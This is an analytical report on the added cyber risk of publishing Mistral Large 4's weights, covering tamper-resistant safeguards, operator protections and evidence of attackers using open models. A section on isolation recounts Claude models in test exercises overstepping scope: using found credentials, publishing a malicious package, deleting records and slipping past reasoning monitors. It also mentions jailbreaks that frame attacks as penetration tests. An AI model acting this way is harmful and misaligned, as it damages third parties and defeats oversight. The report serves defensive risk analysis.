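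Some existing scores help to answer the question because refusals had little or no effect on them. BB Arena recorded no refusals when Large 4 attempted its 100 labs, and the model solved only three. Removing the model's refusals would not improve that result, although further training in hacking might. Testing a modified copy would be most useful on tasks that Large 4 normally declines, such as the openly criminal ones in AgentHarm. It would show whether a copy changed to accept those tasks can also do them well.

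### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have been trying to build *tamper-resistant* safeguards, which still work after someone has tried to train them away. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could eventually teach a model almost anything. The aim is to make this retraining require so much of both that the attacker gains little by starting from the published weights.

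To make safeguards harder to remove, Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the model so that the simulated attack would fail. Their safeguards held up through hundreds of steps of further training, but the model lost some general ability. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model that can no longer answer such questions might still find a flaw in a program when given its source code.

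*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) then re-examined this method and another one. Small changes to the attack could defeat the safeguards, and in some cases repeating the attack with a different random starting point was enough. A developer should therefore not rely on a safeguard that has survived only the attacks its inventors chose, since real attackers will try others. These results do not prove that tamper resistance is impossible.

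A second approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model not to share it, so an attacker only has to undo that training. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach the model that material from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed documents about biological threats from the training data of some of them. To find these documents, they flagged any that contained suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to determine which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

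The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than the safeguards the team had added to finished models for comparison, and the filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. One important weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt or they could find it with a search tool.

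The experiment is encouraging for biology, but Large 4 has about 150 times as many parameters as those models. A larger model may be better at working out missing facts from related ones, and it may learn new material faster, so the result may not hold for a model of that size.

### Whether this could work for cyber skills

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because defenders need much of the same material as attackers. Few customers would miss detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a software maintainer needs a model that can analyze memory errors, trigger them and check whether a patch has worked. Filtering out everything that could help an attacker with those tasks would remove the main capability Mistral is selling to security teams.

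Finding flaws also depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can work out what a piece of code does can often detect unsafe behavior in it, even if the model's training data included little about hacking. To remove this ability, a developer would have to make the model worse at programming, and few customers would accept that.

The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found is also more serious here. Vulnerability reports, security manuals and the source code of many programs are online, and an agent can read them while it works. Removing them from the training data would do little to stop a model that can look them up and understand them.

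Filtering might be more effective against narrower material, such as working malware or techniques for avoiding detection on a network. It would still hurt defenders somewhat, because a model that had never seen malicious code would probably be worse at analysing malware and writing rules that detect attacks.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud, Gema and colleagues trained small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject would collect in a separate group of parameters, which the developer could then delete. Retraining the model to recover that knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. In principle, a developer could keep the complete model for vetted users and publish a version without those parameters. But the researchers tested the method on subjects such as biology, and nobody knows whether the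 skills needed for a cyberattack would separate as cleanly from ordinary programming.

Such a compromise would also disadvantage the defenders Mistral most wants to reach. A bank that can't send its code to an outside service would get the weaker model unless Mistral vetted it and gave it the complete weights, and every extra copy of those weights would add to the risk of a leak.

Mistral could have taken the simpler step of leaving out Large 4's security training. That would probably have made the model worse at reproducing flaws, the task on which it scores best. But Mistral says the model also has security skills that the company did not explicitly train, so some would probably have remained.

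## Protecting a self-hosted copy

An organisation that runs Large 4 on its own hardware has to build its own safeguards, because the barriers on Mistral's API do not transfer automatically. Darth Sahara (2026) made this point on the Russian technology site iXBT on 1 November, three days after the weights came out, in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* ("Mistral has opened the weights of an AI model with a trillion parameters").

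The article presents this as a warning from Mistral and lists the company as its source, but it doesn't quote the warning. Mistral's documentation page for the preview has no such warning, and where Mistral discusses refusals in the release post, it advertises the model's "built-in guardrails". The closest statement is in the preview announcement, where Mistral presented it as a benefit that self-deployment lets organisations do security work "under their own policies". The article also mentions, as Maier reported too, that Mistral was adjusting its safeguards after monitoring live use, so the warning may paraphrase something the company wrote. Without a quotation, the wording is best credited to iXBT.

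The advice is right whoever gave it, but the article confusingly uses "built-in" for the safeguards that stay with the provider. Mistral uses the same word for the guardrails included in the download. An honest operator can replace most of the missing safeguards in seven steps.

### Who may use the model, and on what

The operator should start by listing in writing who may use the model and which systems they may test with it. A software company might list its security team and test copies of its own products. A consultancy would add its clients' systems and the dates each client has approved for testing.

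The list stops a well-meaning employee from using the model to test a supplier's website, and the filter, the firewall and the human reviewers can check requests against it. It takes time but little else, though in an emergency the affected system may not be on it. Signs of failure include active accounts for people who have left and requests that name unlisted systems.

### Isolation, and why to check it

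The model and the machines it runs tests on should have no route to the internet or to the live systems that customers and staff depend on, so that a mistake by the model can't affect anyone else. But this also prevents the model from looking up documentation or downloading software packages, so staff have to bring in whatever it needs.

Isolation can fail unnoticed, because an open connection causes no trouble until something uses it. The operator therefore has to test the isolation from the inside, by trying to reach an outside address and a production server and confirming that both attempts fail. The operator should repeat the test whenever the network changes.

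A model tested without proper network isolation can attack real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. All the exercises were built by an outside partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular in its first report on the incidents, in July. TechSpot later reported that a misunderstanding had led to the mistake.

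In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to hack a fictional company. It found credentials that gave it access to the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

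Telling a model that it is in a simulation is no substitute for closing the connection. It may even make matters worse, because the model can use the claim to dismiss evidence that a system is real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1%.

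None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder, stopped 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old, and stopped 90% of the time when it had just read it. An operator should therefore have its software repeat the list of authorised systems throughout a long job, but rely on the firewall to enforce it.

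Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, takes a similar view and compares the incidents with an earlier case in which OpenAI's test agent got into Hugging Face's production systems. That agent had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, so isolation can fail even when it is in place. The remaining steps are even more necessary for operators who choose to give the model internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one test, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

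These were Claude models, and Large 4 may behave differently. It solved only 3 of BB Arena's 100 labs, so it is probably also worse at breaking out of a sandbox, but using a connection that someone has left open takes little skill. The Claude models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, much like a self-hosted model whose operator hasn't yet added any.

### Filtering requests and answers

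A filter on requests can block openly malicious ones, whether they come from an employee or from someone using an employee's stolen account. Checking the model's answers as well helps when a harmless-looking request produces something dangerous.

Mistral's small safety classifier, which it released in August 2026, is called Shieldstral. Most such classifiers have a fixed list of harmful categories. With this one, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the operator writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this request ask for help breaking into a system outside the authorised list?" The operator can also supply context, which here would include the list itself, and say how strict to be. The classifier then computes a score from the strength of its preference for each answer:

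score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the raw values the model gives the two words. The score runs from 0 to 1, and by default anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company offers no API for the model, so operators have to run it themselves. Self-hosting suits an isolated network because requests never leave it.

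Mistral reports Shieldstral's accuracy as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) gives an average F1 of 84.9% on text and 91.3% on a test of how well the classifier follows unfamiliar policies. The results vary a lot between tests. Mistral's download page for the classifier, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists 99.4% for harmful requests on the HarmBench test, 87.0% for answers on the same test, and 70.3% for prompts on a multilingual test, where a competing classifier scored 86.1%.

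An operator can't work out from these figures how many attacks the filter will miss or how often it will interrupt legitimate work, because Mistral doesn't list false alarms and misses separately. An F1 of 85% could mean that precision and recall are both 85%. It could also mean 95% precision and 77% recall, in which case the filter would miss nearly a quarter of harmful requests.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in a company than in a test. Suppose a filter catches 85% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. On a test in which half the requests are harmful, its F1 is 85%. Now suppose employees send 1,000 requests, only 10 of them harmful. The filter catches eight or nine of those but also flags about 149 harmless ones, and if it blocks every request it flags, the security team will soon look for a way around it.

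A higher filter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful requests. The operator could instead send flagged requests to a person for review, which takes staff time. Either way, the operator should first test the filter on a few hundred of its own past requests and count the false alarms and the missed harmful requests. Mistral lists no tests specifically about cybersecurity, and a security team's legitimate requests look unusually like attacks.

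The classifier takes little compute to run, but Mistral warns that it is less reliable on encoded text and very long documents. The company trained it on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens. Large 4 accepts up to a million, as Cornelißen notes, so the operator would have to split long inputs, and a harmful request spread over several pieces might get through. The operator will hear complaints if the filter is too strict, but may not notice that it is too lenient until somebody reviews the logs.

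### Credentials, tools and approval

The model should have its own account, with access only to what the current job needs. For a code review, that might mean permission to read one product's source code and write to one test machine until the review ends. Its tools, the functions that let it act through other software, should be limited in the same way. The model may need to compile and run a program, but it doesn't need to send email or publish packages.

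Narrow permissions limit the damage if the model makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions hidden in a file it reads. The operator also has to remove stray passwords and keys from the test machines, since Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found during its task. Setting this up takes engineers' time, and some jobs will stop because the model lacks a permission it needs. "Access denied" messages show that the limits work. It is much more worrying if the model's account opens something unrelated to its job, such as a customer database.

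Some actions should wait for a person's approval even when the model can technically carry them out. These include adding a patch to a product, deleting data, and running an exploit anywhere except the test machine. Approval takes time, so operators should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo or affect other people. The Mythos 5 run took almost 1,900 actions, and nobody would read that many requests carefully. If reviewers approve everything within seconds, they are probably no longer checking the requests.

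Reviewers should see the exact command and its target as well as the model's explanation, because the explanation can mislead them. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for reckless behaviour and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

### Logs and a way to stop

A useful log records each request, the person who sent it, the filter's scores, the model's commands and their results, every attempted network connection, and every approval. It belongs on a system that the model's account can't change. After a mistake, the log lets the operator find out what happened, warn anyone affected and fix the cause, though it doesn't prevent the first mistake. Logs take up storage and need protection, since they may describe unrepaired flaws. If a test machine shows activity that isn't in the log,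 the logging has probably failed.

Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed some runs with internet access. It discovered the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found no other case as serious. A smaller operator can make its logs easier to review by recording outside connections separately and setting an alert for them.

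The last step is to set up a way to stop the model without relying on it to follow instructions. One command should end the job, cancel the model's credentials and disconnect the test machines. This limits how long a mistake can continue, but it loses some work and requires regular drills. A drill can reveal, for example, that a program the model started on another machine is still running. Stopping quickly is important because some effects can't be reversed. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but by then other systems had installed it.

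The model should also be able to end a task itself. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company that makes the image viewer from the earlier example hosts Large 4, and a customer reports that a malformed file crashes the program. A security engineer opens a ticket and asks the model to reproduce the crash and propose a patch. The company's software confirms that the engineer and the test copy of the viewer are on the authorised list. It then checks that the test machine can't reach the internet or production, and Shieldstral scores the request below the threshold.

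The model reads the source code and builds a file that crashes the viewer. It then tries to download a library to help it examine the crash. The firewall blocks the attempt and alerts the engineer, who decides the request is reasonable and copies in an approved version of the library. The model uses the library to find the mistake and writes a patch.

The patch stops the crash, but a second engineer tries several variations of the file and finds one that still crashes the viewer. The model revises the patch, and this time all the variations open safely or produce an ordinary error message. The second engineer approves it for the next release. The log entry might look like this:

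| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Reproduce and patch reported crash, ticket 2207, security engineer A |
| Authorised target | Image viewer 6.2 on test machine 3 |
| Isolation check | Internet and production both unreachable |
| Filter scores | Request 0.22, final answer 0.31, threshold 0.5 |
| Permissions | Read source code, write to test machine 3, expired at end of job |
| Blocked actions | One attempted download, engineer A supplied the library |
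| Result | Crash reproduced, first patch rejected, second passed all tests |
| Approval | Security engineer B, after reading the code and trying 12 files |
| End of job | Model stopped, test machine wiped |

The blocked download is useful evidence that the isolation worked. If the firewall had let it through, the model would have finished sooner and the engineer might never have learned that the machine was online.

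### What an attacker can ignore

All these measures depend on the operator choosing to use them. They can also help against a dishonest employee, or an intruder who gets into the company's network and tries to use its copy of the model.

However, an attacker who downloads Large 4 can leave out the filter, give the model any tools and passwords they have, and connect it to the internet so it can reach its targets.

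## Establishing what attackers already have

Attackers were already running AI models without such safeguards before Mistral published Large 4. In the autumn of 2026 they used other open models, closed models they had bought or stolen access to, and ordinary hacking tools that don't need AI. Any harm from Large 4 is in addition to the harm these already allow.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

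On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), in which three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs originally made for red-teaming that let a language model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the officials, attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to closed models without permission. The warning does not quantify the rise in attacks.

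ARTEX is the framework getting the most attention. Its developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, as a tool for authorised security tests. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one and describes a goal in ordinary language. The model's agents then do most of the remaining work.

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. They stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions in South Korea. Another attack, on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

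The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). The bureau uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI, and the models involved are ordinary commercial and open ones. The notice covers campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It is based on reports to the FBI and the bureau's own investigations, so it can't show how common such attacks are overall.

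In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike says it observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of the month left. That is nearly three times as many, but part of the increase may come from analysts learning what to look for. For example, ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in network traffic, which makes it easy to recognise once people know about it.

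This count excludes the outages of mid-November, when Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large US banks all had serious disruptions within a few days of the FBI's first alert. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* on 17 November that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX or to any cyberattack. A week later, Johnson (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that organisations appeared to have caused some of the outages themselves by hurrying to patch flaws found by AI.

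### Japan's breach reports

The most detailed figures come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal information to the government's Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 2,094 reports from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year. Subtracting the monthly figures in Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) from the 2,094 leaves 514 reports for April to June.

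| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The table counts companies' reports, and the daily rate in October was about five times September's. The number of attacks could have grown much less, because many companies store customer data with the same cloud services and one successful attack on a service can produce many reports. On 13 November, an attack on the Japanese provider Plaid led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the commission received from 1 April to 16 October.

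The commission's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms and don't show how the attackers got in. Nippon.com writes only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools.

*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that a private survey by MM Research Institute found 237 breach cases in November. Of these, 52 came through outside services such as email distribution platforms, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer. The difference between the 237 cases and the commission's 830 isn't evidence that attacks fell in November, because the two organisations count different things.

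### Attacks with open models

Investigators have named an open model in several of these attacks. The best-documented case involves Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group it links to the Chinese state. For 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecom providers. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

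According to Kapko's headline, the group compromised 140 targets, but Zorz reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine organisations. The larger number comes from CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70% of the attacks succeeded, which includes cases where it had only moderate confidence. Nine is therefore a minimum, and further investigation could lower the estimate of 140.

Vapor Panda's choice of model was typical. Analysts who examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX found that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their capabilities, their low price and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", meaning that the models tended to help if the attacker presented the job as a security test. The Flash family includes V4.1 Flash, which scores higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

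Price matters because these attacks use a lot of text. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the agents that planned the work processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. An attacker with a limited budget may prefer a cheap, adequate model to a better one that costs several times as much.

Attackers don't need a new model, either. Eric Loui, an intelligence analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers were succeeding with older models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". Before Large 4 came out, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called open models extremely useful for offensive work. It cited an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 performed competitively with the leading closed models of the time on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi 2.5 had come out no more than about two months after those models.

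These cases show that attackers find open models useful, but not that they needed to download them. DeepSeek also sells access through an API, and Zorz does not specify whether Vapor Panda used it. DeepSeek could have noticed the attacks and closed the account only if they went through the API.

Other reports do not name the model. Loui described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an agent, given very basic instructions, found and exploited a way in within 90 minutes. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers in a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America had broken in by hand and only later installed an AI agent. Three to four days after that, they controlled the network's main administrator accounts.

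### Attacks with closed models

Provider-side controls have not kept attackers away from closed models. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT, and the resellers in the NCSC's warning supply access to people who can't or won't open their own account.

Some attackers steal access to paid AI models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation into groups that stole the digital keys companies use to reach these models. The thieves used the keys to run AI that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the AI used in further thefts. Checking customers' identities does little to prevent this, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. The provider can still cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft, so stolen access is less dependable than a downloaded model.

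State-backed groups have misused closed models too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's review of Anthropic's threat reports describes one such group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic has also concluded from its own data that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out every stage of an attack. It can study this because requests pass through its servers. Public evidence about misuse is therefore better for closed models than for self-hosted ones, which doesn't mean that attackers misuse closed models more often.

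### Ordinary tools and old weaknesses

AI has sped attackers up more than it has given them new methods. The NCSC found that attackers exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and that their agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. In the Vapor Panda campaign, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 containing keys that a Greek government body had probably never replaced. The group used those keys to read the organisation's email and other leaked credentials to reach its internal network, all of which a patient human could have done.

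The difference is how many targets one group can attack at once. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that attackers working by hand typically send up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. Many of the extra commands fail, and the volume makes the attacks easier to detect, at least until somebody builds a quieter framework. The NCSC believes ordinary good practice, such as installing patches and replacing old keys, would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

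Attackers will also keep these frameworks. ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI expects the true number of installations to be much higher.

### Why more known flaws can mean more exploited ones

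AI is also adding to the list of known software flaws, including those that organisations were hurrying to patch in November.

More known flaws need not mean proportionally more exploited ones. Many flaws are in programs that few people use, or work only under unusual conditions, and an attacker with one reliable way into a popular product has little reason to learn a second. If AI mostly turns up flaws like these, the share that attackers exploit will fall. If the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws grows as fast as the total. Suppose researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1% of each year's flaws:

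First year: 50,000 × 1% = 500 exploited flaws

Second year: 100,000 × 1% = 1,000 exploited flaws

In this example, defenders face 500 more exploited flaws than the year before, even though the percentage exploited is steady. The count for a recent year can also rise later, because attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw months after it becomes public.

Neither the share nor the number of exploited flaws measures how many attacks take place, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. In November, hackers used a single vulnerability in the website tool Optimizely to put malicious code on sites belonging to at least 178 organisations, according to Stanton. Old passwords and leaked keys usually aren't on the list of software flaws, so attacks like the one on the Greek government body could become more common without changing either figure.

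### Whether attackers have used Large 4

The investigations described above do not tie any attack to Mistral Large 4, and most of their evidence predates the model's release. The Japanese commission's figures end on 16 October, and CrowdStrike's monthly count ends on 30 October, the day after Mistral published the weights. Vapor Panda's 11 days were also over by then. The evidence is a good baseline because it describes what attackers could do before anyone could download Large 4.

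The FBI's November alert does not include Mistral among its examples of models that work with ARTEX. But Greig writes that the framework can use any model, so an attacker with the necessary hardware could connect it to a private copy of Large 4.

Five weeks without a public case would be weak evidence that nobody had misused the model. A victim sees commands arriving on its network and usually can't tell which model wrote them. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's sessions and still could not identify the second model. Mistral can't see how self-hosted copies are used either. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's reports cover only Anthropic's models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

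Investigations also take time. The FBI published its ARTEX alert about three months after the earliest attacks it describes. With the same delay, an attack using Large 4 the day after its release might not become public until the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike reported on Vapor Panda only 12 days after the campaign began, but that group was attacking more than 200 organisations at once, and a smaller operation would be easier to miss.

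## Estimating the added risk of the release

The models and tools that attackers already have are the baseline for judging Large 4. The *marginal risk* of the release is the harm it adds to that baseline, estimated for each threat and then summed:

marginal risk = sum over threats of (expected harm with the release − expected harm without it)

Expected harm is the likely number of successful attacks multiplied by the average damage per attack. Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies next year without Large 4 and 1,010 with it, and each break-in costs $2 million. The release would then add $20 million to a total of about $2 billion. For some threats, the release could reduce harm, if the model helps defenders prevent more attacks than it makes possible.

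Nobody has the data to put real numbers into this formula for Large 4. The formula is still useful because people easily confuse the claim that AI-assisted attacks are dangerous with the claim that this release makes them more dangerous, and the formula separates the two.

The estimate also depends on what the release is compared with. Mistral had already been selling access to Large 4 for three weeks, so the natural comparison is with Mistral continuing to sell access while keeping the weights private. Attackers could have misused that service too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing the open weights with a perfectly guarded service would therefore overstate the added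 risk.

### The six-step method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
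5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with whatever is added.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the method doesn't always favour openness. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open image models had added considerable risk.

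They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. In early 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this. That finding is out of date, now that investigators have traced real intrusions to attackers using DeepSeek. Their judgment also relied on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

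Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't compare a release's risks with its benefits, so it can't show whether a developer should publish a model. They also note that it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

An executive order of October 2023 required the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. It was apparently the first official use of the marginal-risk approach. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

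### Finding unknown flaws

An attacker could give Large 4 the source code of a widely used program and have it search for unreported flaws. Lone hackers, criminal groups and state agencies might try this.

Attackers could already do much of what Large 4 would help them do. They have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs until it breaks. Since August 2026 they have also had GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but they also cite CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable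 open model for cyber work.

Existing defences include layered security, which means an attacker needs more than one flaw to reach anything valuable, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Software makers can also search their own code for flaws with the same tools attackers use.

No public investigation has tied an attack to Large 4, so the evidence that it adds to this risk comes only from tests. Two open models scored higher on the Cyber Index, but Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82% on reproducing and patching memory errors, the highest of any model. If the release does add to the risk, it probably does so for programs written in C and C++, which include web browsers, operating systems and much of the software in network equipment.

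A model that is good at finding crashes can still be bad at turning them into exploits. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the step that gives an attacker control. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Cyber Index does not test this ability, so it is unclear where Large 4 would fall between Kimi K3 and the best closed models.

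Rankings can also miss what a weaker model adds to a stronger one. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested two open models on ten penetration-testing scenarios. On its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, but it approached the problems differently, so the two together were more capable than GLM 5.1 alone. Suppose one model finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a program and another finds 50, including 15 that the first missed. The second model is worse, but an attacker who uses both finds 75 flaws instead of 60. Nobody is known to have measured how many flaws Large 4 finds that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash miss. That number would be a better measure of Large 4's marginal risk than its ranking.

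Maintainers can respond by running Large 4 on their own code before attackers do. This works for a company with a security team and a budget, but it is less realistic for a small project that volunteers maintain in their spare time, even when thousands of companies depend on it. The added risk from this threat is probably small, assuming that Large 4 mostly finds the same vulnerabilities as other open models and that defenders are searching the important code.

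### Exploiting known flaws before users have the patch

A software flaw is easier to exploit once its repair is public, because the repair shows where the mistake was. Developers of open-source software often publish a repair in their source code some time before users receive it as an update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the gap in Firefox. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) ("Open model turns patches into exploits"), Epoch gave the model a released version of the browser, a few simple tools and all public information up to that version's release date. Epoch told it to look for repairs that had not yet reached users, and gave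 no further help. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes such repairs in its code as ordinary improvements, but the model recognised which ones mattered for security.

GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The attack worked on all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October, and cost about $1,000 per version. According to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) ("GLM 5.3 turns fixes into vulnerabilities"), each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about $100,000.

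Attackers usually have more than 48 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median wait of 19 days between fix and release for 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. That is fast by industry standards, and companies typically take many weeks or months to patch the software they run.

Epoch dated its report 29 October, the day Mistral published the weights of Large 4, so an open model could already carry out this attack cheaply when Large 4 was released. Even if Large 4 could do it for half the price, an attacker would save about $500, which is little compared with what stolen passwords can be worth.

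Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment with Large 4. Large 4's skill at reproducing vulnerabilities would help with the early part of the work, but the later part requires chaining several flaws together, and Large 4 did worse than GLM-5.3 on BB Arena's multi-stage labs. Large 4 is therefore unlikely to give attackers much here that they didn't already have.

The defences work equally against every model. Software makers can shorten the patch gap and avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. Users and companies can install updates quickly. An organisation that takes three months to update was already exposed before 29 October, and Large 4 adds to its risk only if more attackers now try to exploit the delay.

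### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

These assessments use scores for the unmodified Large 4. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure what an attacker could achieve by changing the weights.

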